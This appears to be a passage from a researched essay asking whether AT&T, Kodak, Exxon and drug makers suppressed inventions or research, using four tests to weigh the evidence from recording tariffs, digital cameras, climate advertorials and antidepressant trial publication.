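The commission rejected the operator plan as too cumbersome and ruled that tariffs barring recorders were "unjust and unreasonable" and therefore unlawful. But it shared the concern about secret recording, so it required a warning beep every 12 to 15 seconds, later relaxed to 18. In May 1948, after the Bell companies petitioned, it agreed that only the telephone company could supply the beeping device.

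The ruling covered interstate and foreign calls, and Bell estimated that interstate long-distance calls made up 1.3 percent of all calls in 1944. State regulators decided about the rest. Still, the market began to open. Bell companies started leasing answering machines in 1950, Morton reports. AT&T's Peatrophone of 1951 recorded on phonograph turntables, according to Invention & Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000), although the company had built a magnetic machine more than fifteen years earlier. The first magnetic answering machines reached the American market in 1953.

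### How much delay the company caused

Wu measures the delay from Hickman's machine to the 1980s, when answering machines became common in American homes. AT&T can't be responsible for all of those fifty years. Hickman's machine was a six-foot cabinet full of vacuum tubes, which a household in 1935 would not have bought even if the tariff had allowed it. The best machines still cost $800 to $900 around 1970, long after they had become legal, and sales took off in the 1980s as the average price fell below $100. AT&T did add to the cost by requiring an expensive coupling device between the machine and the line, and Morton notes that most local companies dropped their remaining restrictions only after the break-up of AT&T in 1984.

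The delay probably did affect business customers, and it began before Hickman. Phonograph answering machines existed for nearly thirty years before the Bell companies offered them to ordinary subscribers. Hickman's machine might have worked better, but the attachment rules would have kept it off the lines if anyone but Bell had made it. Sales abroad give a rough idea of the demand that the rules blocked. One manufacturer sold about 500 telephone recorders in England before the war, and 1,477 in 39 foreign countries between 1930 and 1945. These figures suggest a modest market among firms that could afford the machines, at least until wartime use showed how useful they were.

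Magnetic answering machines were also hard to get right. European firms had made telephone recorders for years without AT&T in their way, yet in 1949 Begun thought the Swiss Ipsophone was the first to solve the technical problems satisfactorily. It had three recording channels, and its owner could call in and play back messages by saying "Hello, Hello" after the right numbers as the machine counted to ten. If the Ipsophone is the fair comparison, Americans were only a few years behind in 1953.

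The effect on magnetic recording in general was smaller still. Steel tape gave way to a light tape with a magnetic coating, which German engineers used in a recorder called the Magnetophon. Hickman's 1937 reading list includes two German articles about it from 1935. Any American company could have followed that work, but coated tape became established in the United States only after the war, when German technology arrived. AT&T also did not stop Americans from making recorders that were not connected to telephones. By 1939 the Brush Development Company was selling a steel-tape machine, the Soundmirror. It ran its tape more than three times as fast as Hickman's machine and recorded for only a minute or two, so Bell's design was well ahead of it. A determined effort by Bell Labs, perhaps to improve on the German tape, might have brought good tape recorders to America some years earlier, though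 nobody can say how many.

### Was it suppression?

The answering machine meets the first three of the four tests. Managers knew about it because Hickman had demonstrated it. They rejected it in writing and gave the loss of telephone calls as the reason. Size or cost would have been ordinary grounds for dropping the machine, but the passages Wu quotes are about frightened callers. It is unclear how far the order went, since tape research evidently continued.

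On the fourth test, outsiders did not learn of the answering machine, but they could read how the recorder worked. An engineer with the 1937 paper and one of the phonograph machines already on the market could probably have designed something similar, but would have needed permission to connect it to an ordinary Bell line. AT&T suppressed the use of Hickman's invention far more than knowledge of it, and the rules that blocked competing machines did more harm than the secrecy.

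Wu extends the charge to many other technologies, including fibre optics, mobile phones and fax machines, which he says AT&T would "suppress or fail to market". The phrase does not distinguish suppression from neglect, and he cites no memoranda like Hickman's for these other technologies. His most detailed further example is packet switching, the internet's method of sending data in small blocks. The engineer Paul Baran spent years in the 1960s trying to interest AT&T in it, and recalled an attitude that "nobody outside the Bell System knew anything". Because Baran was an outsider, this is a case of AT&T neglecting someone else's idea rather than burying its own research.

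## Did Kodak hide the digital camera?

In December 1975 a young engineer at Eastman Kodak, the company that dominated photographic film, took a picture with a camera that used no film. Kodak declined to sell the camera, but it patented the design, and by 2004 it was selling more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. The patent and later sales conflict with the popular account, in which Kodak's managers buried the invention to protect their film business and so caused the company's 2012 bankruptcy.

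The legend that Kodak hid the digital camera treats three decisions as one. Kodak chose not to sell the 1975 prototype or the far better camera that the same engineer helped build in 1989, and it kept backing film while digital photography improved.

### Sasson's prototype

Steven Sasson joined Kodak in 1973 with a master's degree in electrical engineering. In PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, he recalls that his supervisor, Gareth Lloyd, offered him a choice of two projects. Sasson chose to find out whether a new chip called a charge-coupled device (CCD) was good for anything, rather than model exposure control for movie cameras.

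A CCD is a grid of tiny cells, each of which collects electric charge in proportion to the light falling on it. Sasson's had 100 rows of 100 cells, or 0.01 megapixels. He put it behind a lens from a bin of movie-camera parts. A converter turned the charge in each cell into a four-digit binary number, which allowed 16 shades from black to white, so one picture took up 40,000 bits. Marsh's *How the Digital Camera Transformed Our Concept of History* lists a dozen 4,096-bit memory chips among the parts, just enough to hold one picture. The exposure took a twentieth of a second, but copying the picture from the chips to a cassette tape took 23 seconds. To see it, Sasson had to put the tape into a separate playback unit connected to a television. The camera weighed 3.6 kilograms and ran on 16 AA batteries.

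Sasson's first subject was Joy Marshall, a technician from down the hall. Her dark hair and the white background came out properly, but her face was static. "Needs work," she said, and walked off. Sasson had reversed the order of the four digits that encoded each shade. Black was four zeros and white was four ones, so reversing them made no difference, but the greys in between came out scrambled. He fixed it by swapping some wires.

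### What the managers decided

In 1976 Sasson demonstrated the camera at a series of meetings, where he photographed the people in the room and then showed them the result on a television. Gillis, in *Portrait of inventor who saw the big picture*, reports that the title of his presentation began with "Film-less". Nobody asked how the camera worked, but they did ask why anyone would want to take pictures this way when nothing was wrong with prints. According to SMARTmania's *Šokující pád giganta*, a Czech article on Kodak's fall, someone also asked why people would go on buying film if they could do without it.

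The managers asked Sasson how long it would be before consumers could use such a camera. Kodak's research laboratories told him that matching 110 film, the poorest consumer format he could think of, would take about a million pixels, or two million for colour. Two million was 200 times what his camera had, or nearly eight doublings. He applied Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, and answered 15 to 20 years.

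Kodak did not develop Sasson's camera into a product. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a history based on company archives, attributes this to the camera's low resolution, its high cost and customers' lack of interest in viewing photographs on a television. These reasons would also have applied to a company with no film to protect. Sony, which had no film business, showed a prototype electronic still camera in 1981 with about 28 times as many pixels as Sasson's. It took six more years to bring the camera to market, at an American price of $4,000 instead of the $660 it had first estimated.

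Kodak's patent department asked Sasson for a report on his invention. The company applied for a patent in May 1977 and received it in December 1978, after which anyone could look up how the camera worked. The patent was titled "Electronic Still Camera". Sasson avoided the word "digital" because managers thought it sounded remote and risky.

The 1975 decision passes the first of the four tests, because senior managers had seen the camera work. On the second, they plainly made a decision, but what is known of the meetings comes mostly from Sasson's memory. The third test is arguable, because the threat to film did come up but the camera was unsaleable for other reasons. The decision fails the fourth test, at least from the end of 1978. Kodak neglected the camera in the sense that it declined a project with poor expected returns, and it is hard to say that it was wrong to do so.

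### How the camera came to be "buried"

Sasson told the Associated Press in 2005 that his demonstrations had met "a lot of curiosity, some annoyance" (*Digital, delayed*, The Spokesman-Review). The story reports critics' complaints that Kodak moved too slowly, but doesn't mention an order to keep quiet. The first mention of one seems to date from 2008, when Sasson summed up management's reaction as "that's cute — but don't tell anyone about it" (*At Kodak, some old things are new again*, Bend Bulletin).

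Later versions make stronger claims. V&A's *5 fun facts digital cameras*, a museum web page, says Sasson was under "strict orders" to keep the technology secret. Dutchcowboys' *Kodak vond in 1975 de digitale camera uit en stopte hem daarna in een la* says Kodak put the camera in a drawer. The fact-checking site Snopes examined a widely shared claim that Kodak had hidden the invention from the public, and rated it a mixture of true and false. By 2026 the word "buried" had appeared in a headline, BGR's *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak*. It is unclear who first used the word.

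The 2008 remark is a joke told more than thirty years after the event, and it may not be anyone's exact words. It also fits Sasson's other statements. Digital Camera World's *A 24-year-old was given a “project to keep me from getting into trouble”* quotes a 2015 interview in which he said of the work on the prototype, "It wasn't a secret". Few colleagues knew about it because the project was so small, but he could show the camera to anyone in the company who would watch. If managers told him not to discuss it outside, that was normal for an invention Kodak had not yet tried to patent, since in many countries describing a device publicly before applying forfeits the right to a patent. However, this would explain his silence only until 1977, and Kodak did not show the prototype to the public until years later.

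### The camera of 1989

Kodak kept working on electronic imaging through the 1970s, although Marsh writes that it mothballed Sasson's project and withdrew from digital photography until Sony's demonstration in 1981. Marsh may be right about Sasson's camera, but Vinokurova and Kapoor found that Kodak had assigned 22 researchers to electronic image sensors in 1972. They had a working sensor by 1979, and in 1981 Kodak put it into a $110,000 industrial movie camera that took more than 2,000 pictures a second. In 1986 Kodak built the first sensor with more than a million pixels. A year later it launched a range of equipment for viewing electronic pictures and sending them over telephone lines, but the range did not include a camera, although Kodak had developed one.

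In 1989 Sasson and a colleague, Robert Hills, produced a camera much closer to a modern one. It was a single-lens reflex, in which the photographer looks through the lens that takes the picture, and it had 1.2 megapixels, compressed its images and stored them on memory cards. BGR says that the camera was good enough to sell and that Kodak held it back, apparently for fear of hurting film sales. Snopes quotes a *New York Times* report that someone at Kodak told Sasson the company could sell the camera but wouldn't, because it would eat into film sales. Snopes applies the remark to Sasson's prototypes in general, and some retellings date it to the 1970s. It makes sense only for the 1989 camera, since the 1970s prototype took 23 seconds to store a tiny black-and-white picture and could not have been sold.

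This decision comes much closer to suppression. Marketing staff knew what the camera could do and, if Sasson remembers correctly, gave the threat to film as their reason. That meets the first and third tests. The evidence on the second is one engineer's memory of what he heard, which is weaker than the managers' memoranda that survive in the Bell case. On the fourth test, Kodak was not concealing that it could make such cameras, since it had sold a 1.4-megapixel camera to industrial customers since the mid-1980s.

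The delay was also short. In 1991 Kodak launched the Professional Digital Camera System (DCS), which combined a Nikon film camera's body with a 1.3-megapixel Kodak sensor. The DCS models cost $20,000 to $25,000, and by 1994 Kodak had sold 974 of them. Digital Camera World's *It cost US$995* describes a cheaper camera that also found few buyers, the Dycam Model 1 of 1990, which took 0.09-megapixel black-and-white pictures and was aimed at estate agents and insurance adjusters. So the public probably lost little when Kodak shelved the 1989 camera, and selling a few hundred cameras a year would have had little effect on film sales. The marketers may have feared what the camera would lead to, or they may have used film as a convenient reason to reject an expensive product with few customers.

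### Selling cameras without making money

Kodak's first success in consumer digital cameras was the QuickTake 100, which it designed and manufactured and which Apple began selling under the Apple name in 1994. The camera cost less than $1,000, and about 80,000 sold in the first year, roughly eight times as many digital cameras as all makers had sold until then. Kodak also sold consumer cameras under its own name during the 1990s. In 2004 it took the lead in US digital camera sales, and in 2005 it shipped about 7.05 million cameras in the United States, 24.9 percent of the market, according to figures from the research firm IDC that SMARTmania reports.

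Kodak's digital photography business did not break even until 2003. In 2005, digital sales in the division that included cameras and film rose 29 percent, but the division's profit fell 39 percent. Kodak had kept earning money from film, developing and prints after it sold a film camera, but a digital camera brought in money only when it was sold.

Kodak made money from its digital-imaging patents, though probably not much from the one on Sasson's camera. Snopes says that patent brought in substantial sums, and Dutchcowboys says it ran until 2007. But American patents of that period lasted 17 years from the date of issue, so it expired in 1995, as Marsh says. World sales of digital cameras first passed a million a year in 1999, so the patent can't have earned much from the mass market. Most of the income came from later inventions. By 2005 Kodak had more than 1,000 digital-imaging patents,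 and in December 2012, during its bankruptcy, it agreed a $525 million deal covering about 1,100 of them. The deal combined sales, licences and the settlement of lawsuits.

### Shih's account and the replies

Willy Shih, who joined Kodak in mid-1997 and ran its consumer digital division, disputes the idea that managers failed to foresee the shift to digital. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he says they constantly tracked how fast digital cameras were replacing film. Archival evidence suggests that Kodak's managers had expected the shift for much longer. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) report company forecasts from 1978 that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s, in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, a draft of their later history.

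In Shih's view, Kodak struggled because its expertise lost most of its value. Making colour film meant coating a roll five feet wide with as many as 24 chemical layers, in the dark, as it moved at 300 feet a minute. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete. But digital cameras used general-purpose electronics that anyone could buy, so hundreds of companies entered the market and prices fell. Kodak could not shrink its film factories as fast as sales were falling. For one type of film, a year's sales dropped below a single production batch. Shops had earned good money from developing film, and as that business declined they had no reason to stay loyal to Kodak. Camera phones then destroyed the market in which Kodak had finally built a leading position.

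In a comment under his article, Stephen Waybright, who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on electronic imaging, said the damage came before Shih arrived. In 1990 Waybright was chief engineer of a system that made novelty digital photographs at the Epcot theme park and could deliver prints anywhere in the continental United States the next day. By 1993, he wrote, it was easy to see how to open the service to people with home computers and add picture sharing, but the strategy was to grow digital "only where it was not potentially parasitic to film". Jeffrey Hardy, a consultant to Kodak's motion picture business in the early 1990s, said in another comment that he had warned that digital was coming fast, and that the people around the vice president he worked for rejected his study out of hand.

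Shih agreed with Hardy that there were many people like that, but said top management understood the threat during his time at the company, which he called "a limited slice of history". He has a stake in the argument because he is defending the division he ran, and Craig McGowan, who backed him in the comments, had been a product manager there. Shih's critics have stakes too, since each describes giving Kodak good advice that it ignored. Shih's economic argument is the stronger part of his case because the market shares and falling profits don't depend on his word.

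The critics have the better evidence on how much the film side obstructed digital work, and some of it comes from Shih. He told another reader that the film side had bought an online photo company and given it exclusive rights to online printing, which worked against his own division. Bill Lloyd, who became Kodak's technology chief after Shih's division had lost its independence and had no earlier decisions of his own to defend, said in 2008 that the company seemed to have developed "antibodies against anything that might compete with film". Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed 23 Kodak insiders, who might be expected to favour the company. They also accept that fear of competing with film probably affected some decisions, though they don't think it explains the collapse.

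Both sides can be largely right. Film interests seem to have held back digital projects before 1997, but an earlier start wouldn't have made digital cameras as profitable as film. Waybright's online service is harder to judge, because nobody knows what Kodak could have earned from it.

### The money that went to film

Kodak's decision to keep backing film was not suppression, because it was public and there was no hidden invention or finding behind it. Film was earning billions, so the replacement effect and Christensen's innovator's dilemma both predict that Kodak would keep investing in it.

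The rule Waybright describes is more troubling because it would have decided which digital projects got funded. Kodak did support the Photo CD, launched in 1992, which gave customers high-resolution scans of their pictures on a disc, but they still had to buy film and pay to have it developed. If Kodak funded only projects that didn't threaten film sales, that was agenda selection, which the four tests can't detect.

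Shih says that Kodak's managers did avoid discussing the decline of film in public for many years, for fear that talking about it would make it happen sooner. Shops were already giving film less shelf space. This silence was closer to withholding than anything Kodak did with Sasson's first camera, because the managers knew what was coming and wanted to protect sales. But it fooled few people who followed the company. By 1985 a Wall Street analyst was listing the electronic still camera among the threats to Kodak.

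## What did Exxon know about global warming, and what did it tell the public?

Kodak's managers foresaw a decline in film sales and kept quiet about it. The American oil company Exxon also had good forecasts of a threat to its main product, since burning oil adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and warms the planet. Exxon's scientists published much of what they learned, but newspaper advertisements cast doubt on the same science both before and after Exxon merged with its competitor Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.

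### Exxon's climate research

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs, from a paper the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell Jr. had published four months earlier, showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. In 1979 another employee wrote that, according to the most widely held theory, the current trend in fossil fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050".

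Exxon then paid for its own research, partly with scientists at Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty laboratory. In the most ambitious project, according to InsideClimate News, Exxon fitted a supertanker with instruments that measured carbon dioxide in the air and surface water along its route, to help find out how much of the gas the oceans absorb. The news site's reporters brought many of the internal documents to light in 2015.

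Other Exxon scientists worked on computer models of the climate. In 1982 the company's research arm prepared a briefing on the greenhouse effect, marked it proprietary and circulated it widely among managers. Its best estimate was that the Earth would warm by 1.3 to 3.1°C if carbon dioxide doubled. According to the briefing, there was not yet unambiguous evidence of warming, and nobody was likely to detect a trend before 1995. Brian Flannery, an Exxon scientist, worked with the academic Martin Hoffert on a model of how the oceans delay warming by storing heat. The US Department of Energy published their results in 1985.

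According to InsideClimate News, Exxon ended the tanker project in 1982 and cut its climate research sharply as oil prices fell. The cuts are weak evidence of motive, because Exxon could have made them either to save money as its income fell or to avoid learning more about the problem. Even after the cuts, Exxon's scientists, and later ExxonMobil's, kept publishing on climate change until at least 2014.

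### How accurate the projections were

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how good this work was. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers for temperature projections that stated how much carbon dioxide the forecaster expected. They found 16, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside sources.

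The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, from its publication to 2019 or to the last year it covered. They first compared the warming per decade. But even a good climate model will predict too much warming if the forecaster overestimates how much fuel people will burn. So they also divided the warming by the change in the amount of heat that the atmosphere traps, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre. For example, a model that produced 0.9°C of warming from 1.85 extra watts would score 1.8°C per doubling, whatever the forecaster assumed about fuel use.

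A projection counted as accurate if it differed from the observed warming by no more than the statistical uncertainty. On warming per decade, 10 of the 16 projections (63 percent) were accurate, and on the second measure 12 were. Some documents gave high, low and central versions of the same forecast. If each graph or table counts only once, 10 of 12 were accurate on the first measure and 9 of 12 on the second. The researchers' headline range of 63 to 83 percent comes from these four counts.

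They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no temperature change. If the no-change forecast is typically off by 0.6°C and the projection by 0.2°C, the projection has removed two-thirds of the error and scores 67 percent. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one worse than the no-change forecast scores below zero. The 16 projections averaged 67 percent on both measures, and those from the company's own models averaged 72 and 75 percent. Eighteen projections that academic and government scientists published between 1970 and 2007 averaged 69 percent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent on warming per decade.

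The company's projections also averaged almost the same warming as the independent ones, 0.20°C per decade compared with 0.19°C. Exxon's scientists made a good estimate of when people could distinguish human-caused warming from natural variation. The middle estimate in 11 documents from 1979 to 1985 was the year 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that scientists had detected a human effect.

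Seven of the 16 projections came from the single model that Flannery and Hoffert worked on, so they are not 16 independent results. Projections with wide error bars also pass more easily, and both graphs that failed on warming per decade had no error bars. The 1982 briefing's main projection narrowly failed despite a skill score of 82 percent. The earliest projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming and did worse than a no-change forecast on the second measure.

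Nobody in 1982 could know which forecasts would turn out to be right, so the later accuracy of Exxon's projections is weaker evidence of what its managers knew than the projections' agreement with outside science. Exxon's managers had roughly the same information as a well-read academic, including similar uncertainty. The spread in the company's projections was about 21 percent either way, against 16 percent for the independent ones, and neither range included zero warming.

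### Papers, memos and advertisements

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, had earlier examined what Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil told different audiences. They analyzed 187 documents: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications such as speeches and conference papers, and 36 advertorials, which are paid advertisements laid out like opinion articles. The advertorials ran in *The New York Times* between 1989 and 2004.

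The researchers coded each document by whether it acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by people. Scientists had good reason for doubt in the early years, so the researchers did not count doubts about whether warming was happening in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubts about its cause in documents from 1995 or earlier. In 1990 the IPCC first concluded that warming was happening, and in 1995 it first concluded that people were causing it. Among the documents that took a position, 83 percent of the papers and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did so, while 81 percent expressed doubt.

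The internal documents were less uniform on how bad warming would be. Of the 17 that took a position, eight both acknowledged serious harm and questioned it, and six acknowledged it without reservation. But two-thirds of the advertorials that discussed the harm expressed only doubt, according to a fuller count that the researchers published in 2020.

The companies' public statements sometimes contradicted specific research. Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference at 1.3°C. Casting doubt was partly a deliberate strategy,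 since a 1988 Exxon public affairs memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. ExxonMobil also funded outside groups that questioned climate science, a method tobacco companies had used earlier.

### ExxonMobil's defence

ExxonMobil says it "unequivocally" rejects the allegation that it suppressed climate research. It has published a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles its scientists have written since 1983, and it accuses journalists of quoting selectively from its internal documents. It put some of these documents online and invited people to read them all and decide for themselves.

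The list of articles is a good answer to the charge of suppression, and Supran and Oreskes accept it. They wrote that the question was how the company communicated about its research, not whether it had suppressed it. The complaint of selective quotation is weaker against their study than against a newspaper story, because they coded every relevant internal document they could find, including those ExxonMobil chose to release.

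Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, criticized the 2017 study in the same journal. Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered his two main points in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*. One was that they had examined less than 3 percent of the companies' advertorials in the newspaper. They replied that at most 4 percent of the advertorials took any position on global warming, so a relevant sample had to be small.

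The sample's source was a bigger concern than its size. It came from PolluterWatch, a Greenpeace project, and campaigners might have missed advertisements that were less useful to them. In 2020 the researchers searched the newspaper's archive themselves and reported the results in an addendum. Among advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72 percent expressed doubt and 21 percent acknowledged human-caused warming. They say the new evidence strengthened their conclusion. The contrast with the papers and memos was still very large, though somewhat smaller than they had first reported. Over the whole period from 1972 to 2009, doubt made up only about half of the positions. The later advertorials mostly acknowledged the problem indirectly, by discussing ways to cut emissions without saying that emissions cause warming.

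Swarup also objected that the study blurred two separate companies. This is a serious point, because the early research was Exxon's but Mobil placed the advertorials that appeared before the 1999 merger, so a conflict between them does not show that either company contradicted itself. The researchers answered with the advertorials that ExxonMobil placed after the merger, when one company employed the scientists and paid for the advertisements. Of the 16 from 2000 to 2004 that took a position, 12 expressed doubt. In one 2004 advertorial, the company said that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change. That same year, its scientists published papers on how the oceans could help to stabilise carbon dioxide levels.

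They also found that Mobil had known about the problem. An internal report of 1983 described estimates that carbon dioxide could double within the next century and warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C. Its writers noted "considerable scientific uncertainty", which was fair at the time, and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. So Mobil can be accused of misleading the public, but there is much less evidence of what it knew than there is for Exxon.

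ExxonMobil also hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in the document-coding method the study used, to review it. Her review was negative, and Swarup cited it. Supran and Oreskes point out that he did not disclose the payment, that the review never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and that ExxonMobil commissioned it for its defence in lawsuits. Those are reasons for scepticism, but they do not show that the review is wrong. The better reply is that Swarup did not dispute the coding of any particular document. When Supran and Oreskes independently coded the same 36 documents, they agreed on the overall position of 89 percent of them.

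The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for Supran and Oreskes's 2017 study, and both have advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in those companies. They disclose these interests, and anyone who suspects bias can check their coding because the documents are public.

### A public contradiction

Exxon's climate research easily passes the first test, since scientists briefed the Management Committee. The 1988 memo partly meets the second and third, but it records a decision about what message to send and contains no order to stop research or hide a result. The research fails the fourth test because outsiders could read the company's papers and other scientists were reaching the same conclusions without Exxon's help. Exxon kept some individual forecasts to itself, including the 1982 one, but it had no important secret about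 the climate.

This public contradiction may have misled people more than secrecy would have. Supran and Oreskes estimate that a typical scientific paper reached tens to hundreds of readers, while a newspaper advertisement could reach millions. Few drivers would have checked an oil company's advertisement against its scientists' work in a Department of Energy volume. The disclosure theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that companies do not mislead.

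If governments limited warming, oil companies might have to leave some of their reserves in the ground, where they would be worth nothing. Supran and Oreskes found 24 company documents that touched on this risk, some of them published, but no advertorial that mentioned it.

### The lawsuits

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil under the state's securities law, claiming that the company had told shareholders it used one figure for the future cost of climate regulation while it used another in its internal planning. In December 2019, after a trial, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had not proved that ExxonMobil misled investors. He stressed that this was a securities case and not a climate change case, so his ruling did not decide whether the company's advertisements had misled the public about the science.

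Cities, counties and states have brought that broader charge. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and another oil company, Suncor, in 2018. They allege that the companies increased sales by misleading people about the dangers of fossil fuels, leaving local taxpayers to pay for floods and wildfires. Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid to toss Boulder's* (2026) reports that the companies deny wrongdoing. They argue that federal law bars the suit because it amounts to regulating pollution from other states.

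Colorado's highest court let Boulder's lawsuit go ahead in May 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on October 5, 2026. The justices did not examine the deception claims, as Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case as Trump administration urges court to* (2026) notes, but they had to consider whether the case was mainly about deception or pollution. Justice Elena Kagan asked whether the companies' argument would also have blocked the states' suits against tobacco companies. Woodruff's *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?* reports that the companies' lawyer called the tobacco suits "a more traditional misrepresentation claim", and Kagan replied that Boulder's complaint was full of alleged misrepresentations too.

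The conservative majority seemed sympathetic to the companies, though some justices asked whether the appeal had come too early. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the Court could split 4–4, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. On November 20 the decision was still pending, according to Andrée, Christensen and Paul (2026), in *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*, and it will probably not come before spring 2027. A broad ruling for the companies could end many of the 30 or more similar suits. In Washington State, ExxonMobil and other companies are seeking an immediate appeal against a ruling that lets two tribes pursue their claims, and a court official has noted that the Supreme Court may soon settle an overlapping question (Riley (2026), in *Oil Giants Fight For Quick Appeal Of Tribal Climate Suit Order*).

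A Supreme Court win would only allow Boulder to continue its lawsuit. After eight years, no jury has heard its evidence on what the companies knew and what they told the public.

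## How often do drug companies withhold unfavourable trials?

Unlike the research at Bell, Kodak and Exxon, drug trials are listed before their results are known, and outsiders can get the list. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, and specify in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the data. Later it must report the results of that analysis and submit the raw data, which the agency's statisticians check.

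Drug companies do not have to publish their trials in medical journals, where doctors would normally read about them. Researchers can count the unpublished trials by going through the FDA's files.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drug applications for the FDA, worked with colleagues to compare the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*). In every trial, some patients took the drug and others took a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. When the researchers could not find an article, they sent the manufacturer a certified letter asking whether one existed.

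The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning the drug clearly beat the placebo on the main measure the company had chosen in advance. Journals published 37 of them. The agency had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Only three of those were published as such, while 11 were published as positive and 22 were not published.

A negative trial can be reported as positive because most trials measure several things. A company might plan to judge its drug by patients' total score on a depression scale, find no difference, and then lead the article with another score on which the drug did better. All 11 articles highlighted a positive result on a measure other than the planned one, and nine left out the result on the planned measure.

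A doctor who had read every article would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51 percent. The articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the average difference between patients on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which reflects how much individual patients vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. If the articles had reported their trials exactly as the FDA did, the average would have been 0.37. The missing trials therefore account for about 0.06 of the exaggeration, and favourable reporting for the other 0.04.

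Each of the 12 drugs did better than a placebo when the researchers combined all its trials, but the journals overstated the benefit of every one, by 11 to 69 percent.

Without the FDA's list, nobody could have reliably detected the withheld trials from the published articles. Researchers often look for missing trials with a funnel plot, which plots each trial's result against its size. The results of small trials vary widely by chance, so if the small trials with bad results are missing, the plot has a gap on one side. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* describes funnel plots of the published trials for all 12 antidepressants. None showed a visible gap, although two-thirds of one drug's trials were unpublished.

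### Did newer drugs do better?

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the study, under the same title, for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive trials | 38 | 15 |
| – in journals as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Negative or questionable trials | 36 | 15 |
| – in journals as such | 3 | 7 |
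| – in journals as positive | 11 | 2 |
| – not in journals | 22 | 6 |
| Average effect, FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Journals accurately reported 47 percent of the newer drugs' negative trials, compared with about a tenth of the older drugs'. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved. That check is lenient, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials.

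The improvement was uneven across drugs. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, and reviewers elsewhere called the trials' results "astonishingly unfavorable". Journals had published every trial of the two newest drugs, including five negative ones.

The list of the 30 trials also shows which ones had a number in a public trial registry. All eight negative trials with a number reached a journal in some form, six of them as negative. Only one of the seven negative trials without a number was published as negative. This pattern is consistent with registration making a difference but doesn't prove it, because the registered trials were probably newer and most of the unregistered ones tested a single drug.

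Favourable reporting may not have ended with these drugs. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (2026), one critic, the psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy, argued from his reading of the files that a leading journal had presented a depression trial as strongly positive when the FDA had judged it negative.

### Study 329

The counts show that negative results went missing, but they don't explain why. Internal documents reveal the motive for one trial, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers.

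SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline, sold paroxetine in the United States as Paxil. In Study 329, according to MDedge, 275 patients aged 12 to 18 received paroxetine, an older antidepressant called imipramine, or a placebo. Paroxetine failed on the measures the company had chosen in advance. In a confidential 1998 position paper on Study 329 and a second unsuccessful trial in adolescents, company staff warned that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work in this age group. They planned to publish the favourable parts of Study 329.

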